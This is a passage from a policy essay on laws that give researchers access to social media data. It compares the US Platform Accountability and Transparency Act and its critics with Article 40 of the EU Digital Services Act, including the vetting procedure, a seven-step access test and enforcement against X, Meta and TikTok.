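| Business accounts and paid content | Registered business accounts, accounts paid through a platform's revenue program, and promoted posts | Further data for local research |

The thresholds of 10,000 views and 25,000 followers match those in PATA. The case for the view threshold is good, because a few posts get most of the attention. In a random sample of about 10,000 YouTube videos, 3.67 percent had more than 10,000 views, and those videos accounted for almost 94 percent of all views. A study of Facebook that Edelson co-wrote found that the top 1 percent of public content in American English accounted for 58 percent of its total distribution. The case for the threshold of 1,000 engagements is less direct. Abdo and colleagues support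 it mainly with evidence that comments and likes are also concentrated on a few videos, which does not show where to set the threshold.

A fixed number of views also means something different in India than in the Solomon Islands, so the authors add the top 2 percent. But in a very small community, a post could be in the top 2 percent after a handful of people had seen it. The authors say such posts should not count as public, but they set no minimum size and leave the judgment to researchers.

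Platforms would provide data through a standing service, such as a searchable archive or an API, and in response to individual requests. A platform would have to offer the standing service once it had 10 million monthly users worldwide, and a separate one for any country where more than a tenth of the population used the platform. Researchers could also collect the data themselves, and the authors, Edelson and 19 others, want them to have legal protection when they do. The authors also propose that the largest platforms have third parties audit the accuracy of the data they supply, which is narrower than a general audit of a platform's conduct.

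### Privacy and government surveillance

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford University, supports transparency laws but told the Senate in May 2022 that they could do serious damage if Congress drafted them badly. She said in *Statement of Daphne Keller* (Keller, 2022) that "we cannot have both optimal research and optimal privacy." To check whether a platform removes posts fairly, for example, researchers need to see the posts it removed. Some will show a mother breastfeeding or discuss a named person's cancer. Removing usernames does not solve this privacy problem, because researchers have identified people in supposedly anonymous health records and Netflix viewing data.

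Edelson had addressed privacy in her testimony the previous September, saying that lung cancer researchers do not publish smokers' names and that misinformation researchers have no need to reveal anyone's identity or browsing habits. This is a reasonable answer for studies of ads, but it doesn't address Keller's objection, which is about what researchers see as well as what they publish. The Knight Institute makes a better argument, that American law already allows research on sensitive medical records, mostly with patients' consent but sometimes without it. The country has therefore accepted a similar trade-off before, but this doesn't show that PATA makes it well.

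Edelson's argument is stronger for public posts. She compared posting on a public page to putting a notice on a town bulletin board, where the intended audience is everybody. Keller agreed that people have the least claim to privacy in ads and in posts from commercial publishers. But Keller was close to PATA's threshold of 25,000 Twitter followers, and she said that crossing it would change what she wrote and end her casual exchanges with old friends there. Abdo and colleagues think people with that many followers should expect their posts to be public. But their framework excludes anything posted before an account crossed the threshold, and it replaces most commenters' names with anonymous identifiers, though they admit that many commenters would still be identifiable.

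Keller also feared that a transparency law could give the government a way around the legal limits on surveillance. Police normally need legal authority to get private data from a platform, but a researcher who received the same data might find evidence of a crime and report it. The Knight Institute's draft banned any use of collected data for government surveillance, but the senators left that ban out of their 2021 version. According to PolicySoup, S. 3292 does have a provision on withholding researchers' data from government requests. *Better Access* excludes police, intelligence and defense agencies from its definition of a researcher. These limits can protect data given to selected researchers, but they can do little to keep police from using a public archive, which anyone can read.

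### Who approves the research

Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, testified at the same hearing and opposed mandated disclosure. In *Privacy and Other Challenges for Mandated Internet Platform Disclosure* (Harper, 2022), his main complaint about the NSF's role was that the bill set no limit on the subjects the agency could approve. He warned that a future administration might support studies of gun owners' social ties, LGBTQ political organizing or churchgoers' illicit relationships. Harper also objected to the bill's immunities because people harmed by a data leak would have nobody to sue if everyone had followed the FTC's rules.

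The current bill partly addresses this. It limits access to noncommercial projects in the public interest and requires each request to be necessary and proportional, according to PolicyRisk. But federal agencies would still choose the subjects, and the bill bars court challenges to approvals, removing a check that might have reassured critics like Harper.

The objection is much weaker against the three laws Edelson requested in 2021, because none of them requires the government to approve a project in advance. People could see ads and popular posts whatever their research topic. Under the safe harbor, a court would judge a project only if a platform sued. Harper disliked that too, because courts would have to decide which subjects were of "public concern." He preferred to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An amendment would help some researchers, but it would not have removed the threat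 to Ad Observer, because Facebook's letter relied on its terms of service and Facebook could still have sued for breach of contract.

Harper thought nobody had yet shown that voluntary cooperation with platforms had failed. The R Street Institute's *Imperfect Legislative Solutions for Researcher Access to Social Media Data* also favors voluntary agreements, and cites four studies of the 2020 election that researchers conducted with Meta's help and published in *Science* and *Nature*. Edelson had already told Congress that voluntary transparency had failed, and the closure of CrowdTangle two years after Harper testified made her claim harder to dispute. Abdo and colleagues add that companies in such partnerships can control the research questions and methods. The election studies show that good research is possible when a company cooperates, but they don't show how to study a company that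 refuses.

### Trade secrets and the First Amendment

The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, warns that PATA could expose the design of platforms' algorithms, letting competitors copy them and giving companies less reason to invest in new ones. PATA's sponsors addressed this concern in the 2021 draft by barring the FTC from requiring disclosures that would reveal trade secrets and having platforms review papers before publication.

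That review gives the company under study an early look at the findings and a chance to delay them. In *Better Access*, Edelson and her co-authors complain that platforms' demands to approve papers threaten the independence of research. PATA's review is milder because the FTC has the final say and only confidential information is covered. The trade-secret objection hardly applies to Edelson's own requests, which concern ads and posts that people have already seen. R Street partly agrees with her, since it suggests legal safe harbors for researchers and a framework for sharing data on viral content.

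The constitutional objection is harder to answer. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make private parties speak as well as its power to silence them. Harper argues that PATA's definition of an algorithm amounts to "automated editorial choices" because it covers decisions about which posts to show and in what order. The government can inspect mines or firearms dealers without a warrant because the dangers are plain, but he says platforms deal in speech and nobody can promise that disclosure will produce benefits concrete enough to justify the intrusion.

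In 2019, a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it struck down Maryland's disclosure requirements for online campaign ads, partly because they compelled speech and were not tailored closely enough to the state's goals, as Keller told the Senate. The ruling is awkward for Edelson because ad disclosure was the first law she asked for. Keller hoped that careful drafting could avoid the problem and urged Congress to have its own lawyers study it. Edelson's testimony did not discuss the First Amendment, and neither did any of the supporters quoted in the 2026 announcement. The safe harbor is less vulnerable on this point because it does not require platforms to disclose anything.

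## Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act

Congress has not passed PATA, but the European Union passed a law mandating access in 2022. Article 40 of the DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

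### Two routes to data

Article 40(12) covers data that people can already see on the service. Researchers apply directly to the platform, which must respond without undue delay and, where technically possible, supply the data in real time. Applicants can work for a university or a nonprofit group. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.

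Article 40(4) covers data the public cannot see. Here the researcher applies to a regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, to become a vetted researcher. Vetted researchers must also belong to a research organization and promise to publish their results free of charge.

Both routes are open only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The Act's list of these risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. Vetted researchers can also study whether a platform's measures against these risks work.

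### From application to access

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of supplementary rules known as the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure for accessing non-public data. The European Commission adopted it in July 2025, and researchers could apply from October 29.

Each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, though researchers may ask for data that is not in it. They apply through a Commission website, describing their funding, the data they want, why they need it, the risks of using it and how they will reduce those risks. They can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. Either way, the coordinator in the platform's country decides.

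That coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a "reasoned request" for the data or tell the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. The request specifies the start and end dates of access and its conditions. For example, the platform might send the data to the researchers or let them work on it only inside a secure computing environment.

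The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. If it disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which it pays for and which the coordinator can decline. The two sides have 20 working days to start mediation and at most 40 more to finish it. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands, though the platform can go to court.

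Two of the rules would have mattered in Edelson's dispute with Facebook. A platform cannot restrict which analysis tools researchers use, as Facebook reportedly did in 2021, unless the reasoned request specifies the restriction. The delegated act also states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This gives a platform a lawful basis for sharing personal data that a reasoned request covers. The platform would therefore find it hard to argue that its privacy duties prevent it from sharing the data, as Facebook argued about its FTC order.

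### The 2023 report

More than two years before researchers could apply for data under Article 40(4), Edelson co-wrote a report on how the provision should work. Her co-authors were Inge Graef, a law professor at Tilburg University, and Filippo Lancieri, a researcher in law and economics at ETH Zurich. They wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose members include regulators, companies and universities. The report acknowledges "support and/or input" from Google, TikTok, Booking.com and the British and French media regulators, and states that none of them is responsible for its contents. Google and TikTok would have to hand over data under the rules it discusses, so the places where it lets platforms refuse deserve a close look. But most of its recommendations put the burden on platforms.

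Edelson, Graef and Lancieri (2023), in *Access to Data and Algorithms*, argued that no type of data should be ruled out in advance. The Act's preamble mentions data on the accuracy and testing of moderation algorithms, training data and apparently even code. Edelson and her co-authors conceded that this passage might apply only to regulators, but thought a narrow reading would greatly weaken the law. On their reading, a request needed a link to the EU, so Article 40(4) could not have supplied the data for Edelson's studies of American elections. But a platform could not refuse a request merely because it stored European users' data outside the EU.

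They were more cautious about data a platform does not yet have. Researchers might want a platform to run experiments on its users, for example, which could be expensive or unethical. They rejected a general duty to produce new data on request. But they feared that platforms would record less so that they had less to disclose, much as Chaslot had warned British lawmakers about internal research. They therefore wanted regulators to make platforms collect data that is vital to understanding a major risk.

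The delegated act largely supports them on this point. Its preamble lists records of what individual users saw, data used to personalize recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. The dispute over scope has continued, however. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to limit the word to aggregated, anonymized datasets that they have defined themselves.

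### The seven-step test

The authors proposed a test based on three principles for deciding whether a platform must provide particular data. Both the request and any objection to it must fit the purposes of the law. Researchers should get no more data than they need. The platform should provide the data in the least intrusive way that still lets researchers answer their question.

Suppose, in an example that is not from the report, a university team asks a video platform for three months of logs showing which posts it recommended to users aged 13 to 17 in Spain. The team wants to know whether the platform shows many more dieting videos to teenagers who watch a few. The coordinator would work through seven questions.

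1. Does the purpose of the request match the purpose of the law? It does, because the DSA's systemic risks include harm to minors and to mental well-being.
2. Are the data sufficient for that purpose? The logs can show what the platform recommended and in what order. They cannot show whether anyone developed an eating disorder, so a team that wanted to study illness would need other data.
3. Are the data the minimum needed, or does any excess carry only minimal risk? The team can manage with a sample of accounts and has no need for names or private messages. If the logs also contain the total number of likes on each post, the platform can leave them in, because removing harmless totals would mean building a new database for no benefit.
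4. Would disclosure directly cause a clear harm that is more than speculative? A detailed viewing history could identify a child, which is a clear harm. A vague warning that somebody might misuse the logs would not count.
5. Does the law recognize this harm as a reason against disclosure? It recognizes threats to privacy, security and trade secrets. Bad publicity for the platform is not on the list.
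6. Can technical and legal safeguards reduce the harm while still meeting the request? The platform could replace account numbers with random codes and keep the logs in a secure environment. The researchers and their university could sign a confidentiality agreement.
7. Does the interest in access outweigh the harm that remains? Here it probably does. Researchers with test accounts can find out what the platform is capable of recommending, but only the logs show how often it recommends such posts to real teenagers.

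In a similar case, the authors say researchers should be able to get even a highly protected dataset to study whether a recommendation algorithm contributes to suicidal feelings among teenage girls, if they could not study the risk effectively with other data.

### Objections and refusals

Edelson and colleagues wanted platforms to justify their objections in detail, because only the platform knows what data it holds. They proposed that the platform say what it can provide and on what terms, and that the researchers then be able to reply. A platform that objects on security grounds should explain who might misuse the data, how, and with what result. Some objections would meet this standard. For example, if a platform detects hate speech with a list of banned words, anyone who gets the list knows which words to avoid.

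The paper also proposed checking the objection against the platform's own conduct. If a very large number of employees can open a dataset without significant safeguards, the platform cannot credibly claim that it is too dangerous for vetted researchers. In the illustration, the platform would have a weak case if thousands of its staff could search the teenagers' logs, and a stronger one if only a small, closely monitored team could. Because a platform might restrict internal access just to win the argument, the paper still called for regulators to weigh each claim on its merits.

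This is a good way to expose exaggerated security claims, but it is less useful for settling questions about privacy. Wide access inside the company shows that the company accepts a risk, but the teenagers whose data is in the logs may not. On privacy, the authors relied more on safeguards. They pointed to Finland's system for medical data, which gives researchers detailed records only when they cannot answer their question with aggregate figures.

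X later gave an example of the inconsistency they had in mind. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that X objected on confidentiality grounds to giving researchers public data while selling equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

The authors would let a platform refuse access if the data are highly sensitive and the research would add little to the understanding of systemic risks. They expected refusals over trade secrets to be exceptional. Even so, this arguably gives platforms more room to refuse than the Act's preamble, under which commercial interests "should not lead to a refusal" of data necessary for the research. The delegated act stays closer to the preamble, treating commercial concerns as a reason to change how researchers get the data, not as an automatic reason to withhold it.

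### How the test compares with Edelson's 2021 demands

Under the 2023 test, a regulator has to judge each research project. The rules on ads and public posts that Edelson requested from Congress in 2021 required little such judgment, because they did not depend on the research topic.

Most of the difference arises because the 2023 test has to deal with non-public data. For ads, the three authors kept to the simpler approach. Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to maintain a public archive of all their ads, and the authors argued that platforms could not invoke trade secrets because the legislature had already chosen disclosure. They reasoned the same way about the names of private individuals who buy ads. Article 39 requires platforms to publish these names, although Facebook had objected to Ad Observer collecting them. To protect the people who see ads, they recommended that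 platforms not publish targeting details that describe fewer than 100 users.

The test still gives platforms more grounds to object than anything in Edelson's testimony does, and it could take far longer to apply than a rule about view counts. Because the report has three authors, it does not reliably show how far her own views had changed.

### The coordinator in the platform's home country

The authors worried most about who would make the final decision. Regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg had struggled to enforce the GDPR against technology companies that were important to their national economies. Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish coordinator decides on most requests for social media data.

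Edelson and colleagues thought the DSA might be even worse than the GDPR in this respect. Under the GDPR, a majority of data protection authorities can overrule the lead authority, and these authorities had used that power to force Ireland's authority to make stricter decisions. Edelson's group found no equivalent for researchers' requests under the DSA. Some drafts had let the Commission decide, but the final version did not. The group feared that the authorities responsible for the new right could make it useless in practice, since even a small change to how a platform anonymizes data can ruin a study.

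They suggested that the Commission set detailed vetting rules for the whole EU, and that approval by the researcher's own coordinator count as strong evidence in favor of a request. If the platform's coordinator still refused, they wanted it to give its reasons publicly. The delegated act sets common requirements and a common deadline, but it still leaves the final decision to the platform's coordinator.

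The paper also called for a central public database of every request, every company's reasons for objecting and every final decision. Under the delegated act, coordinators must publish a summary of each request they send to a platform, along with the conditions of access and any later changes. They do not have to include the platform's arguments, and they publish the summary only after approving a request. Researchers can therefore learn what others have obtained, but they cannot tell from the record whether a coordinator is rejecting too many applications, which was the paper's concern.

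Another proposal was to create special "DSA Research Grants," partly funded by fines under the Act, because a team might win a grant for a project and then fail to get the data. A committee of researchers, funders and coordinators would judge the funding and data requests together, and winning a grant would speed up approval. Platforms would advise the committee but not vote. The delegated act adopts only a little of this. It requires applicants to say whether their funding is secure or still under review, and to include the funder's evaluation if they have one.

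### The first requests

By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The subjects included illegal content, transparency in advertising and AI features. The Commission said coordinators were still assessing the applications, and that it had met the platforms that day to help launch the first requests.

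Nearly seven months had passed since the system opened. A researcher who applied on the first day should have had an answer by about the end of February, unless the coordinator extended the deadline. The Commission did not say when the 49 applications arrived, so the figures do not show whether coordinators were late. They also do not test the authors' fear about Ireland, which depends on how coordinators decide contested requests.

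### Enforcement over public data

The open disputes have been over researchers' access to public data under Article 40(12). The Commission has opened proceedings against AliExpress, X, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to provide this data. AliExpress settled in June 2025 by making binding commitments. Edelson and colleagues left Article 40(12) out of their analysis, remarking that the DSA did not explain it well.

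In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access. At this stage a company can still avoid a fine by offering commitments. The Commission's May 2026 list of results on public data included the AliExpress settlement and a fine against X, but no final decision against Meta or TikTok. The Commission has since accepted commitments from Meta on a different matter, the tools people use to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*; Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026).

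The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, €40 million of it over researcher access. It found that X had defined eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and banned them from collecting public data independently.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. X promised free access, faster screening of applications, and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission clarified several points and approved the plan anyway (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the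 plan and must then submit an independent audit.

X's promise on scraping removes the kind of contractual ban that Facebook used against Ad Observer. It is narrower than the researcher safe harbor Edelson asked for, because it binds only X and does not protect researchers from other legal claims. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could also still block researchers' software.

Even researchers who get access may receive an incomplete record. Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts' recommendation feeds, then looked for the same posts in the platforms' research tools. Meta's tool excluded 49.35 percent of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Within weeks, 17.7 to 23.3 percent of the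 TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was roughly double for political content. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sent to a browser. The missing fields on the two platforms included moderation labels and signs that a platform had reduced a post's reach.

The researchers cannot establish from a few test accounts what share of all posts is missing. They also count everything a platform recommends as public, including posts by people with small followings, some of whom may not expect strangers to study them. But a post that reaches millions is hard to call private, however few followers its author has. The study also supports Edelson's 2021 argument that researchers need to collect their own samples, since Bekavac and Palmieri could find the gaps only by comparing Meta's and TikTok's tools with data they had gathered themselves.

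They want X's auditor to make the same comparison. The DSA already requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, but the auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist. In the first round, only the audit report on X was critical, and X then hired a different auditor.
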